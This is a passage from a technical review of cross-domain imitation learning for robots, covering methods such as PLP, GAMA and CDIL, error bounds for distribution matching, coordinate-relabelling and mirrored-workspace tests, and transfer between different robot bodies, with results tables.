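The full alignment objective is L_BC + λ_MMD L_MMD + λ_TCC L_TCC. The weight λ_MMD is always 0.1. The weight λ_TCC, when used, is 0.2 in most tests and 0.1 in the camera tests.

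The state s that the decoder receives in L_BC contains everything needed to choose an action except the task label, so the decoder can learn to choose actions largely on its own and bypass the common policy. In a test where the camera moved, success was 0.68 without this input and 0.38 with it. Watahiki and colleagues therefore leave it out in their arm tests but keep it in the mazes, where a robot with legs needs its own joint readings to act. GAMA's action map normally has no such input. When they added it, GAMA's success at transfer from a simple point robot to the four-legged Ant in the small maze rose from 0.01 to 0.31. PLP with TCC scored 0.50, so much of the original gap between the two methods came from the difference in inputs.

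PLP also depends heavily on source actions. Success in the larger maze with swapped axes fell from 0.84 to 0.17 in a version that predicts the next code instead of the action and learns the target robot's actions separately. A video of the source robot would be enough source data for CDIL, but not for PLP in its normal form.

### Freezing the ends and mixing proxy data back in

In the adaptation phase, PLP freezes the encoder and decoder and updates only the common policy. If the encoder kept training on old-arm data, its codes for the old arm could diverge from those for the new arm, and the common policy would learn the shelf task in codes that the encoder never produces for the new arm.

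Freezing isn't enough, because alignment is never perfect. Suppose one component of the code is always slightly higher for the old arm. A common policy trained only on the old arm can learn to rely on this component and then fail when the new arm produces a lower value. Watahiki and colleagues therefore mix proxy demonstrations from both arms back into training, using twice as much proxy data as shelf data in some tests and an equal amount in others. Training on the new arm's proxy data penalises changes to the common policy that would spoil its output for that arm. It cannot correct the policy's output at shelf height if no proxy task reached that height.

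Freezing the encoder also has a drawback, because it may discard information that the target task needs but no proxy task does. To keep more of this information from camera images, Watahiki and colleagues add a loss that trains the network to reconstruct the image.

### When the robots divide their time differently

GAMA, CDIL and PLP are all designed to match distributions, but even a perfect match can be wrong. Suppose two robots move between rooms A and B, and in the proxy data the source robot spends 80% of its time in room A and 20% in room B, while the target robot spends 50% in each. If a method gives both robots' states codes with exactly the same distribution, some of the target's room B states must share codes with the source's room A states.

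If the source codes identify the room correctly, 80% of them are room-A codes, so exact matching requires 80% of the target codes to be room-A codes too. Only 50% of the target robot's states are in room A, so at least 30% of its states must be in room B but have room-A codes. If the task requires turning left in A and right in B, the robot turns the wrong way in those states. The match can also be exact with 70% of the target codes wrong, if every room-B state gets a room-A code and 40% of room-A states get room-B codes.

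Allowing some mistakes on the source robot doesn't remove the problem. Let q be the share of codes that a given rule classifies as "room A". Exact matching makes q the same for both robots, so the rule is wrong on at least |0.8 − q| of the source states and at least |q − 0.5| of the target states. These two error rates add up to at least 0.3.

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved a general version for classifiers that learn from labelled source data and unlabelled target data:

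ε_src + ε_tgt ≥ ½ (d(Y_src, Y_tgt) − d(Z_src, Z_tgt))².

The left side adds the error rates in the two domains. Y is the distribution of the true labels, here the rooms, and Z is the distribution of the codes. The Jensen-Shannon distance d is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The bound applies when the labels differ between domains by at least as much as the codes do, so matching the codes more closely raises the minimum error. For the two rooms with perfectly matched codes, the bound gives a minimum of about 0.04, far below the 0.3 from direct counting. Zhao and colleagues say that the bound is not always tight, but it is useful because it holds for any algorithm and any amount of data. It also holds when each domain has its own encoder, so PLP's domain label does not exempt PLP from the bound.

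These theorems are about classification, and they apply to a robot only where the right action depends on the label. If the robot should do the same thing in both rooms, a method that confuses the rooms does not hurt its performance.

Zhao and colleagues also trained digit classifiers with a discriminator that matched the codes of two image collections. In four pairings with different digit frequencies, accuracy on the target collection rose within ten training iterations and then slowly fell, while accuracy on the source collection kept improving. If the same happens in a robot test, the result depends on when training stops. If the experimenter picks the stopping point by watching the target robot do the target task, the test is no longer zero-shot.

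Equal frequencies would not be enough either. In another of their examples, source points are spread evenly between −1 and 0, with label 1 in the right half, and target points are spread evenly between 1 and 2, with label 1 in the left half. Shifting the source points right by one unit and the target points left by one unit makes both sets fill the range from 0 to 1, but their labels are now opposite, so any classifier's error rates on the two sets add up to 1. This is the same problem as the corridor's reflection, and only better proxy tasks or labels can rule it out.

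A flexible enough map can make even unrelated behaviours match. Franzmeyer, Torr and Henriques (2022), in *Learn what matters*, point out that a map can turn any distribution into any other by matching their percentiles. For instance, it could send the 30th percentile of a walking robot's hip angles to the 30th percentile of an arm's gripper heights. They therefore use the same map at every time step and compare transitions between states.

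### Corrections for unequal frequencies

Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, extend the bound to any number of labels. As a correction, they weight each source example before matching by its label's frequency in the target domain divided by its frequency in the source domain. In the two rooms, source states in A get weight 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and those in B get 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. This makes the weighted source data half in each room, so correct codes match exactly. They can estimate the weights without target labels, using the classifier's errors on source data and its predictions on target data, but they must assume that examples with the same label already have the same codes in both domains.

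*Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (2019) loosens the matching instead. A code can be at most a fixed number of times as common in the target domain as in the source domain, but it can be rarer. In the example of the two rooms, a limit of at least 2.5 allows the correct codes. A looser limit also allows more wrong codes, so someone still has to judge how much the frequencies might differ.

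GAMA and CDIL have a separate discriminator for each proxy task, so the match is not distorted if one robot has more demonstrations of a certain task. It is still distorted if one robot moves more slowly in room B within the same task. PLP's MMD loss pools the tasks, so both kinds of mismatch can distort it. The simplest precaution is to sample the proxy data so that both robots spend similar shares of time in each area.

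### Whether MMD is safer than a discriminator

Watahiki and colleagues argue that a discriminator forces the robots' distributions to match completely, even when the robots visit states at different rates, and that maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is less strict. But with their kernel, MMD also reaches zero only when the distributions are identical. Tachet des Combes and colleagues list both discriminators and MMD as ways to align the raw distributions.

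In the two-room example, if the codes form tight clusters far enough apart, κ is about 0 between clusters. L_MMD is then 0.68 + 0.50 − 0 = 1.18 when the robots have entirely separate codes, and 0.68 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.18 when both have correct codes for the rooms. Correct codes remove 85% of the loss, and the remaining 15% pushes towards wrong ones. An ideal discriminator measures the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is the square of the distance d. The divergence falls from 1 to about 0.07, so 7% remains. By this count, MMD does not penalise correct codes any less than the discriminator does.

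The balance with other losses may protect the codes. Giving a room-B state a room-A code raises the BC loss if the rooms need different actions, and when λ is small, the BC loss can outweigh the alignment loss. The same applies to a discriminator loss with a small weight. The two methods train differently, though, when the two sets of codes do not overlap. A good discriminator then separates the sets perfectly whether they are near or far apart, so its output gives little guidance on how to bring them together, while MMD tends to change more smoothly with distance.

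The experiments partly favour MMD. Watahiki and colleagues replaced the MMD loss with a discriminator in six tests. Without TCC, MMD had the higher average success in all six. With TCC, each method had the higher average in three, and most of the results varied a lot between training runs. In their plots of the codes for the point robot and Ant, the discriminator made the two sets overlap but scattered states that belong together. The researchers did not vary how much time the robots spent in each part of the maze, so unequal frequencies are only a possible explanation.

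### Two simpler comparison methods

Watahiki and colleagues also compare PLP with two methods that have no explicit alignment loss. The first, called the contextual policy, is a Transformer, a network that processes sequences. It takes a whole source demonstration and the target robot's recent observations, and outputs the target robot's next action. They train it on pairs of proxy demonstrations, one from each domain. For the shelf task, they give it a shelf demonstration from the old arm without updating its weights.

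The contextual policy has no adaptation phase. It cannot train on the shelf task because training requires a matching demonstration from the new arm, which the test withholds. If it fails at an unfamiliar movement, this may mean only that there were too few proxy tasks to teach it to follow demonstrations in general.

The second is flat BC, an ordinary network that takes the state, domain label and task label as input. It trains on the same proxy demonstrations as PLP and then on the source demonstrations of the target task. It lacks a fixed shared code, and adaptation updates all its weights, so it can learn the shelf task in a part of the network that only the old arm's states activate. In the camera tests, the flat policy kept making the proxy movements in the target domain.

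PLP without MMD and TCC is a more informative comparison because it keeps the three parts and the freezing but trains with only the BC loss. It came close to full PLP when both robots used the same action format and the target task resembled the proxy tasks, so sharing a policy can align the codes to some extent without a matching loss. The difference between this version and flat BC is the combined effect of the three-part design and the freezing, which these results do not separate.

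| Method | Needs source actions | Target-domain data beyond proxy demonstrations | Use of source demonstrations of the target task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAMA | yes | none | train a source policy that runs between fixed maps |
| CDIL | no | random movement | help train the maps, then become training data for a target policy |
| PLP | yes | none | update the common policy only |
| Contextual policy | yes | none | serve as input, with no training |
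| Flat BC | yes | none | update the whole network |

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

More recent work often avoids expert proxy demonstrations in the target domain but still learns from unpaired data. In *Domain-Invariant Per-Frame Feature Extraction for Cross-Domain Imitation Learning with Visual Observations*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) start from images of a source expert and of the source and target robots moving at random. Their method, DIFF-IL, first uses a discriminator to align the codes of single frames, then aligns those of four-frame sequences. They argue that earlier methods, which aligned whole sequences directly, left domain-specific information in the codes.

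DIFF-IL also labels frames by time. A frame from the source expert gets a value that rises from 0.5 at the start of the run to 1 at the end, and a frame from random movement gets 0. A network learns these values from source images, and its predictions help reward the target robot for reaching later stages of the task. The two-room problem also applies here, because at first the target data contains only random frames, while the source data contains both random and expert frames. Unlike a zero-shot method, DIFF-IL then has the robot practise in the target domain. As the robot improves, its new frames join the data, and the mismatch should shrink.

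In 2026, Chu and colleagues replaced distribution matching with a comparison of values. Their method, AdaptDICE, first trains a function Q on source data for the target task, which estimates how much reward will follow a given action in a given state. It then learns a map G from target states to source states and a map H from target states and actions to source actions, by minimising

|r(s, a) + γQ(G(s′), H(s′, a′)) − Q(G(s), H(s, a))|.

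Here s′ is the state that follows s, a′ is the action the current target policy takes in s′, and γ discounts later rewards. The reward r comes from a classifier that distinguishes the target domain's few expert runs from its other data. The formula requires the translated values to be consistent from one step to the next, but doesn't require the robots to visit states equally often.

Values can also be ambiguous because all points at the same distance from the goal in an open room have about the same value, so G could put the robot on the wrong side of the goal. AdaptDICE also learns directly from the target expert runs, which can correct this. It combines the evidence from the two domains with a weight that depends on the estimated error of each.

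### Hand-designed shared interfaces

The main alternative to a learned correspondence is to have an engineer define one. The policy outputs a small change in the position of the end-effector (the gripper or tool at the end of the arm), plus a command to open or close it. Each arm's own controller works out the joint movements. "Five centimetres up" has the same intended meaning for both kitchen arms, however many joints they have.

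In the block-lifting test by Watahiki and colleagues, the two arms differ in joints and grippers, but both take a change in three-dimensional position and a gripper command. The action correspondence is therefore largely in place before training, and the method mainly has to align the observations. PLP with the BC loss alone did about as well as full PLP. Most of the tests by Kim and colleagues and by Raychaudhuri and colleagues use joint-level actions instead, so a method also has to discover which joint movements correspond. Success rates on "a different body" therefore measure different things in the two settings.

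A shared observation interface can describe the objects instead of the robot. Franzmeyer and colleagues select parts of the source state automatically by measuring how well each part distinguishes real expert transitions from random pairs of expert states. In a block-pushing game, this method favoured the blocks' positions over the robot's. An engineer could have made the same choice by hand. The automatic method needs no proxy tasks, but the target robot still has to practise.

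End-effector commands are usually the sensible starting point for transfer between two arms with similar grippers. They do not help when the camera moves, or when a legged robot must learn to walk from the movements of a robot without legs. A transfer test with a shared interface should include a policy that uses the interface but has no alignment loss, since that policy's success shows how much of the transfer comes from the interface the engineer designed.

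## Testing transfer between mirrored or relabelled coordinates

The simplest transfer test keeps the robot and its world the same and changes only the numbers that describe them. In the Point-to-Point (P2P) maze of Watahiki and colleagues, the robot is a simulated point that forces push around a flat maze. Its state consists of its position (x, y) and velocity (vx, vy), and its action is a force (ax, ay).

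### Building the test

The target domain is the ordinary maze. The source domain is the same maze, but a few lines of code between the policy and the simulator swap the x and y axes in every observation and multiply every action by −1. The target pair ((x, y, vx, vy), (ax, ay)) therefore corresponds to the source pair ((y, x, vy, vx), (−ax, −ay)).

For example, suppose the target robot is at rest at x = 2, y = 5, and a force of 1 along the x axis moves it slightly. With made-up numbers for the movement, the same event looks like this in the two domains:

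| | Target domain | Source domain |
|---|---|---|
| State before | (2, 5, 0, 0) | (5, 2, 0, 0) |
| Action | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| State after | (2.1, 5, 0.2, 0) | (5, 2.1, 0, 0.2) |

A positive first action component raises the first position reading in the target domain but lowers the second position reading in the source domain. A source policy that has learned to raise the second reading therefore outputs (−1, 0). If the experimenter copies this policy unchanged into the target domain, the same output lowers the first reading, so the robot moves at a right angle to the correct direction.

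This is a bigger change than a mirror image. If the code also swapped the two forces and kept their signs, the source domain would be a reflected maze in which each force still moved the reading for its own axis. Fickinger and colleagues use this kind of maze in their test, reflecting positions and forces in the same way. Their test changes only the layout of the maze, while P2P also changes the link between commands and movements.

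The robot cannot observe the goal, so the policy must rely on the task label. Holding out one goal as the target leaves 18 proxy tasks in the small maze ("umaze"), from six goals and three starting areas, and 100 in the larger maze ("medium"). For the adaptation phase, Watahiki and colleagues used about 400 source demonstrations of the held-out goal.

Anyone who builds such a test should first replay some converted recordings. If a target recording is converted to source coordinates and run through the code, it should trace exactly the same path, so a sign error will show up immediately. The two domains should also have separate recordings. If the source demonstrations are relabelled copies of the target ones, the two datasets match point for point, which makes their distributions easier to match than they would be with real data.

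### Scoring the correspondence directly

Since the two domains are the same world, the experimenter knows the true correspondence and can check whether a method has found it. Watahiki and colleagues sample 1,000 pairs of corresponding states and encode them all in the learned representation. The alignment score is the share of states whose nearest code from the other domain belongs to their true partner. Guessing would succeed 0.1% of the time. For GAMA, which has no shared code, they measure distance between states instead.

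In both mazes, PLP's extra losses (MMD and TCC) improved the score, but behavioural cloning (BC) contributed the most. A more lenient version of the score, which accepts a partner among the five nearest codes, showed the same pattern.

The score can be too strict. If 1,000 states are spread along a ten-metre corridor, neighbouring states are about a centimetre apart, so an error of one centimetre counts as a miss even though the robot would steer the same way. Watahiki and colleagues add that a network may give similar codes to different states that need the same action, which lowers the score without hurting performance.

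The score can also be too high, because it depends on which code is nearest, not how near it is. Suppose the source robot at position p gets the code (p, 0) and the target robot at the same position gets (p, 1). Every state's nearest neighbour in the other domain is its true partner, so the score is perfect. But a shared policy trained only on source data has never been trained on codes whose second component is 1, so its output for them could be anything. It would be useful to also report the average distance between true partners, divided by the average distance between random states.

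### Success rates

The table shows the share of trials in which the target robot reached the held-out goal, averaged over nine runs, with the standard deviation across runs.

| Method | Small maze | Larger maze |
|---|---|---|
| PLP | 0.48 ± 0.36 | 0.93 ± 0.05 |
| PLP with TCC | 0.68 ± 0.39 | 0.84 ± 0.08 |
| GAMA | 0.71 ± 0.40 | 0.42 ± 0.19 |
| CDIL | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.62 ± 0.35 |
| Contextual policy | 0.47 ± 0.08 | 0.28 ± 0.20 |
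| Flat BC | 0.28 ± 0.23 | 0.24 ± 0.22 |

Many of the standard deviations are large, so small differences between averages mean little. Another variant, in which the robot must take a detour, mainly tests new movements.

CDIL's design probably contributes to its perfect score in the small maze. It doesn't use source actions, so the inverted forces don't affect it and it only has to learn the swapped axes. Its state map also trains on the route to the held-out goal, while PLP's frozen encoder does not. Because the small maze has only six other goals, that route may include states that were rare in the encoder's training data.

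In the larger maze, PLP has 25 other goals to learn from and does much better, while CDIL and GAMA do worse. The two mazes differ in layout, route length and number of proxy tasks, so the comparison cannot show which of these caused the reversal. An experimenter could test the effect of the number of proxy tasks by training every method in the larger maze with only six proxy goals. A ranking of methods from one maze is weak evidence about their ranking in another, even when the relabelling is identical.

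P2P-obs is a variant of the larger maze that swaps the observations but leaves the actions unchanged. On it, full PLP succeeded 94% of the time and PLP with only the BC loss succeeded 92%. When the actions were also inverted, full PLP still succeeded 93% of the time, but the BC-only version fell to 48%. Only the action format differs between the two variants, so the inversion must have caused the drop.

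A likely reason is that BC groups states by the command they need. When only the observations change, corresponding states need the same command, so this grouping helps align them. Corresponding states need opposite commands, however, if the actions are inverted. The command (1, 0) moves the target robot towards higher x and the source robot towards lower x, so BC can group states in which the robots should move in opposite directions. The action decoder receives the domain label and could correct the sign, but the BC loss doesn't require it to do so. An experimenter who tests only changed observations could therefore wrongly conclude that a method needs no alignment loss.

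Adding source domains did not help either. Watahiki and colleagues found that success in the larger maze fell when they divided a fixed number of demonstrations among more source domains. Keeping the number per domain constant reduced the drop, but success was still no higher than with one source domain.

Passing P2P is evidence that a method can recover a relabelling from unpaired demonstrations, but not that it can handle a physical difference, because both robots have the same mass, meet the same walls and can make the same movements. The relabelling is also mild, since each reading keeps its units. A 30-degree rotation of the axes, which would mix the two positions, might be harder to recover. Failure is easier to interpret here than in most transfer tests, because the target robot can certainly do the task and an exact correspondence exists.

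### Mirrored workspaces

Mirroring a workspace differs from relabelling its coordinates because the arm is not mirrored too. In the kitchen, the demonstrations might have the cup on the right and the shelf on the left, and the test might swap them. Reflecting the recorded gripper path gives the path the arm should now follow, but the arm may not be able to follow it in the same way. A joint that turns from −90 to +150 degrees can reach +120 but not its mirror image, −120. A gripper with one fixed and one moving finger approaches the cup differently from the other side. Some tasks also depend on handedness. For example, mirroring the motion that tightens an ordinary screw gives the motion that loosens it.

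Even with two arms, one on each side, the correspondence depends on how the arms are built. *RoboSTD* (2026), a method for turning one-arm demonstrations into two-arm training data, derives the rule from the geometry of rotation. Let M be the reflection that swaps left and right, and let R(v, θ) be a rotation by angle θ about the axis v. Then

M R(v, θ) M = R(Mv, −θ),

so reflection changes both the axis and the sign of the angle. If the left arm is a true mirror copy of the right arm, its axes are already reflected, and every joint angle simply changes sign. More often, the robot has two identical arms mounted symmetrically. In that case, a joint whose axis runs from left to right, such as one that tips the arm forward, keeps its sign. A joint whose axis lies in the plane between the arms, such as one that swings the arm sideways, reverses it.

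Suppose the right arm has swung 30 degrees sideways and tipped 40 degrees forward, written (30, 40). The left arm's mirrored pose is (−30, −40) if it is a mirror copy of the right arm, but (−30, 40) if the two arms are identical. Negating both angles on a robot with identical arms would tip its left arm backwards.

Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how well a known reflection works in practice in *MirrorDuo*. They flipped the camera images of each demonstration from left to right, reflected the gripper poses and actions to match, and trained on a mixture of original and mirrored data. The engineers supplied the correspondence, whereas in P2P the method has to discover it, so the score mostly shows how far the physical set-up departs from a perfect mirror image.

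In simulation, the policies were trained on 200 demonstrations from one side of the workspace and tested on the other. The best version put a square nut on a peg in 95% of trials on the original side and 93% on the mirrored side. In a task with a coffee machine, it succeeded in 62% of trials on the original side and 33% on the mirrored side. These figures average the three best evaluations during training, so they overstate typical performance.

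The real arm had to move a soft toy into a bin. Zhuang and colleagues used error on held-out demonstrations to choose which saved version of the network to test, which avoids that bias. The arm succeeded in 87% of trials on the original side but only 20% on the mirrored side, with 30 trials on each. Five real demonstrations from the mirrored side raised the success rate there to 83%, while a policy given the same five demonstrations but no mirrored data reached 3%. The mirrored data clearly helped, but mostly by preparing the policy to learn from a few real demonstrations, so the result is much stronger evidence for few-shot adaptation than for zero-shot transfer.

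Much of the difficulty comes from the images. The robot's wrist sticks out to one side, and flipping the image puts it on the other side, which never happens in reality. Moving the simulated camera back brought the elbow and shoulder into view and lowered the best policy's zero-shot success on the nut task by about 30%. With the camera off to one side, zero-shot success fell to zero, even though Zhuang and colleagues had shifted the images to centre the gripper. In the mirrored arrangement, this camera showed a face of the peg not visible in any demonstration.

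### Reflection-equivariant policies

Instead of adding mirrored data, an engineer can build the symmetry into the policy. A policy π is reflection-equivariant if

π(M(o)) = M(π(o))

for every observation o, where M now reflects whole observations and actions. Reflecting what the robot observes then reflects what it does. In the five-cell corridor, an equivariant policy that moves left from cell 2 must move right from cell 4. This suits the task "reach either end" but is wrong for "reach cell 1", unless the goal is part of the observation and moves to cell 5 in the reflection. In the middle cell, a policy with one fixed output has to stay put, because staying is the only action that is its own mirror image.

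Zhuang and colleagues also tested a network designed to be equivariant. When trained only on the original side, it scored 92% on the nut task there and 0% on the mirrored side. Adding mirrored data raised the mirrored-side score to 54%. They attribute the poor transfer to the random noise that this type of policy uses to generate actions. That explanation seems incomplete, because any noise value is as likely as its mirror image, so the noise should not favour one side on average. An exactly equivariant network should also gain almost nothing from mirrored copies of its own data, so the improvement suggests that some other part of the system was not symmetric.

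*EquiBim* (Zhang, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) encourages policies for two-arm robots to be equivariant without requiring it. It adds the penalty ‖π(M(o)) − M(π(o))‖ to the training loss, which works with any network. On eight simulated tasks, average success rose from 34.1% to 43.6% for policies that used camera images and joint commands, but by only 2.7 points for those that used images and gripper-pose commands. The tests used tasks with a natural left-right symmetry, a simulated robot with symmetric arms and a camera near the robot's centre, all of which favour the method. Success still fell on some tasks, notably handing a block from one arm to the other.

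Mirrored data can also replace some demonstrations on two-arm robots. *RoboSTD* reports an average success rate of 66.5% on ten simulated tasks from 50 one-arm demonstrations per task, compared with 67.6% from 100 real two-arm demonstrations. The same 50 demonstrations without conversion gave 39.1%. A language model also planned which arm should do what and when, so mirroring alone does not account for the gain.

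Anyone testing a pretrained policy in a mirrored workspace should check which side its earlier training favoured. *RoboSTD* reports that 64.3% of gripper events were on the right in a sample of 10,000 recordings from Open X-Embodiment, a large pooled collection of robot data. The pretrained policy π0 succeeded in 75.9% of right-arm tasks and 66.3% of left-arm tasks, while ACT, a policy without pretraining, succeeded in about 50% with either arm. Transfer from left to right could therefore look better than transfer from right to left for reasons unrelated to the transfer method.

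In several experiments, *REKI* (2026) mirrors about half of the training samples and begins each mirrored sample's instruction with the words "mirror world". The label lets the policy distinguish flipped images from real ones, so it need not learn that a real wrist can appear on the wrong side. But the policy may come to depend on the label to perform mirrored skills, and instructions for a real mirrored workspace would not include it.

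A designer can run two versions of the test to distinguish a failure to find the reflection from the effects of physical asymmetry. In the first, code flips the images and reflects the actions while the objects stay where they were, which makes it a pure relabelling like P2P. In the second, someone physically moves the objects to the other side. If a method does well in the first version and badly in the second, the likely cause is asymmetry in the arm, gripper or camera.

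## Testing transfer to a different robot body

When two domains differ only in their coordinates, the experimenter knows exactly how they correspond and that the target robot can do the task. When the body changes, the experimenter may know neither. The new kitchen arm may be too short to reach the shelf, or may reach it only by putting its elbow somewhere the old arm's elbow never went. The experimenter has to choose which bodies to compare, what kind of command the policy outputs, what else to hold constant, and whether to test one pair of robots or a large population.

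### Which bodies to compare

Kim and colleagues argue that a correspondence can exist even when the demonstrator has more joints than the imitating robot, because several of the demonstrator's states can count as one state of the robot. This works if the task needs only the joints that the robot has and the two movements share a structure, such as a repeating cycle.

In one of the easiest pairs used to test GAMA, a pendulum learns from a cart balancing a pole. The pendulum's angle and speed should match the pole's, while the cart's own position and speed have no counterpart. Because this much of the correct state map is known, the experimenters could measure each method's error, which averaged 0.18 for GAMA and 1.62 for the best rival. In another pair, a four-link snake learns from a three-link snake. GAMA matched two neighbouring joints of the longer snake to the two joints of the shorter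 one and kept the rhythm of the wiggle. This looks sensible, but its error can't be measured because there is no true map to compare it with.

GAMA's main test on a new body, E-R2R, has a two-link arm learn from a three-link arm, with joint-level states and actions. In a plane, a two-link arm can reach any ordinary point in at most two postures. A third joint leaves one angle free, so the longer arm can reach most points in infinitely many. GAMA matched the first joints of the two arms and paired folded postures with folded ones. The two-link arm then had to reach 12 new goals or, in the E-R2P variant, push a block. GAMA clearly outperformed a policy pretrained only on the target arm's own proxy demonstrations. This baseline is worth copying because it shows how well the target robot performs without transfer from the source.

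Watahiki and colleagues chose bodies that differ much more. In Point-to-Ant (P2A), the source is the point robot from the maze tests, which has 4 state dimensions and 2 action dimensions. The target is the four-legged Ant, which has 29 state dimensions and 8 action dimensions. In Ant-to-Spider (A2S), the source is Ant and the target is a six-legged robot. R2R-Lift transfers a block-lifting skill from a simulated Sawyer arm to a simulated UR5e arm. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the success rate on the target task over nine runs.

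| Test | PLP | PLP with TCC | GAMA | CDIL | Contextual policy | Flat BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P2A, small maze | 0.53 ± 0.42 | 0.50 ± 0.41 | 0.01 ± 0.03 | 0.01 ± 0.02 | 0.32 ± 0.25 | 0.33 ± 0.43 |
| P2A, larger maze | 0.54 ± 0.26 | 0.70 ± 0.17 | 0.00 ± 0.01 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.17 ± 0.12 |
| A2S, small maze | – | 0.80 ± 0.30 | 0.10 ± 0.14 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.01 ± 0.01 | 0.42 ± 0.38 |
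| A2S, larger maze | – | 0.45 ± 0.18 | 0.04 ± 0.05 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.25 ± 0.20 |
| R2R-Lift | 0.63 ± 0.37 | 0.71 ± 0.21 | 0.09 ± 0.15 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.09 ± 0.19 | 0.22 ± 0.40 |

Ant's own proxy demonstrations already show it walking to 25 other goals in the larger maze, so the source, a point robot without legs, only has to supply the route to one more. The method therefore needs to match places in the maze, not gaits, and Watahiki and colleagues score the alignment in P2A by position alone. The two mazes have the same shape but differ in scale and in the directions of their axes, so P2A involves a change of coordinates as well as a change of body. To measure the effect of the body alone, an experimenter should first convert the point robot's readings to Ant's scale and axes.

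GAMA probably scores near zero because its action map receives only the source action, which here is a pair of forces. The point robot can travel right by applying the same two forces at every step. The map then outputs the same eight joint forces at every step, and a legged robot can't walk with constant joint forces. The state map could in principle compensate by encoding the phase of the stride in small changes to the translated position, but the discriminator penalises unnatural source states. In the example runs that Watahiki and colleagues show, GAMA's Ant never leaves its starting place. The action map's limited input can't be the whole explanation, however, because adding Ant's own state to that input, which helped in the small maze, raised success in the larger one only to 0.11.

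CDIL has a related problem in the other direction, because its state map has to produce Ant's 29 state values from the point robot's 4. Those 4 don't include leg positions, so the map has to generate them without data and is likely to produce impossible movements.

The small-maze results are too noisy to rank PLP against flat BC. The gap between 0.53 and 0.33 is about one standard error of the difference, so chance could easily produce it. In the larger maze, the gap between 0.70 and 0.17 is more than seven standard errors.

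Transfer between similar bodies can score lower than transfer between dissimilar ones. In the larger maze, PLP with TCC scored 0.70 from a point to Ant (P2A) but 0.45 from Ant to Spider (A2S), even though Ant and Spider look much more alike. Spider may be harder to control. To find out, the experimenter could train a policy on Spider's own demonstrations of the target task and use its score as a ceiling. Comparing scores between pairs of bodies requires a ceiling for each target robot.

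### Which commands the policy outputs

The Sawyer and UR5e arms in R2R-Lift share end-effector commands, which removes much of the difference between their bodies before learning starts. The transfer is therefore between more similar machines than it appears from their observations, which contain 32 numbers for the Sawyer and 37 for the UR5e.

The two robots' observations also overlap. Both describe the joints and the end-effector, and the task label identifies where the block starts. In the adaptation phase, the policy learns from the Sawyer that a new label means going to a certain place and closing the gripper there. The UR5e has to go to the same place. Since both observations include the end-effector's position, the encoder mostly has to learn which entries hold it and how much to ignore the joints.

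PLP with only the BC loss scored 0.64 ± 0.35 here, close to full PLP's 0.63. The BC-only version also came close to full PLP in the larger P2A maze (0.52 against 0.54), where the two robots' commands have nothing in common. A good BC-only score is therefore weak evidence about the interface, although Watahiki and colleagues partly credit the shared commands for the result here.

Two further experiments would give a clearer answer. One is to repeat the lifting test with joint-level commands and measure how much each method's success rate drops. The other is to train an ordinary policy on the Sawyer, giving it only the end-effector's position, the gripper's opening and the task label, then run it unchanged on the UR5e. If that policy also succeeds in about two thirds of trials, the test contains almost nothing for a transfer method to learn.

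The target block's position also affects whether the lifting test requires extrapolation from the proxy tasks. The 16 proxy tasks, taken from the 27 starting points, combine the two heights and eight table positions that the target does not use. If the target is at the middle height, the proxy blocks lie above and below it. If it is at the top or bottom height, they are all below or all above it. On the table, a target at the centre or the midpoint of an edge lies within the area that the other eight positions span, while a target at a corner lies outside it. Only 5 of the 27 possible targets are therefore within the proxy range in both height and table position, and the other 22 require some extrapolation. The extrapolation in height may be mild, because a gripper that lifts a block from a low point passes through greater heights on the way up, though it never grasps anything there.

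A shared command format is not enough for policies that use camera images. In *PALM*, Wang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained policies on a simulated Franka arm and tested them on a UR5 with a different gripper, without any demonstrations from the UR5. Every policy output relative movements of the end-effector, and the same hand-written program first moved the gripper close to the object. On the new arm, an ordinary BC policy lost 79% of its success rate, while PALM lost 10%. PALM crops the image around the gripper, draws three coloured axes over the gripper to mask its appearance, and removes the joint angles and the horizontal position from the input. Without the crop, the loss was 65%, and without the drawn axes it was 47%. An engineer chose all these steps by hand, so the result shows how much a well-designed interface can achieve without any learned correspondence. PALM assumes the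 camera's position is known and everything important happens near the gripper.

### What to hold equal

A new arm usually comes with other changes, such as a new camera mount or starting posture, so a low score can have several causes. In the *PALM* experiments, the loss was 10% for a new arm, 6% for a rotated camera and 21% for both. If the two effects were independent, the combined loss would be 1 − 0.90 × 0.94, or about 15%. The difference is small, but it suggests that testing each change separately can somewhat overstate how robust a policy will be on a robot with both changes.

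Three simulation benchmarks from 2026 handle this problem differently. Qwen (2026) built RoboTwin-XE to test vision-language-action (VLA) models, which are large pretrained policies that turn images and an instruction into robot actions. *Cross-Embodiment Transfer via Behavior-Aligned Representations* (Sridhar, Gao and colleagues, 2026) introduced RoboCasa-X, a set of kitchen tasks. *OmniAct* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a policy on computer-generated arms.

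| Benchmark | What changes | What stays fixed | Target-task data from the test robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin-XE | arm's appearance, joints, link lengths and reach; also background, lighting, clutter and table height | camera placement, starting pose of the gripper, tasks; scenes and layouts are the same for all test robots | none |
| RoboCasa-X | arm; for one target robot, also the gripper | command format, controller, test camera view, types of task and scene | 50 demonstrations per task |
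| OmniAct-Bench | generated arm and gripper; scene | simulator and six families of task | none |

For RoboTwin-XE, Qwen's researchers fine-tuned each model on demonstrations from a single two-armed platform, the AgileX ALOHA, in clean scenes. They then swapped in ARX-X5, UR5 and Franka Panda arms and computed joint angles that put each gripper in the same starting pose. Their own model, Qwen-RobotManip, succeeded in 23.9% of trials, compared with 7.5% for π0.5, another VLA model.

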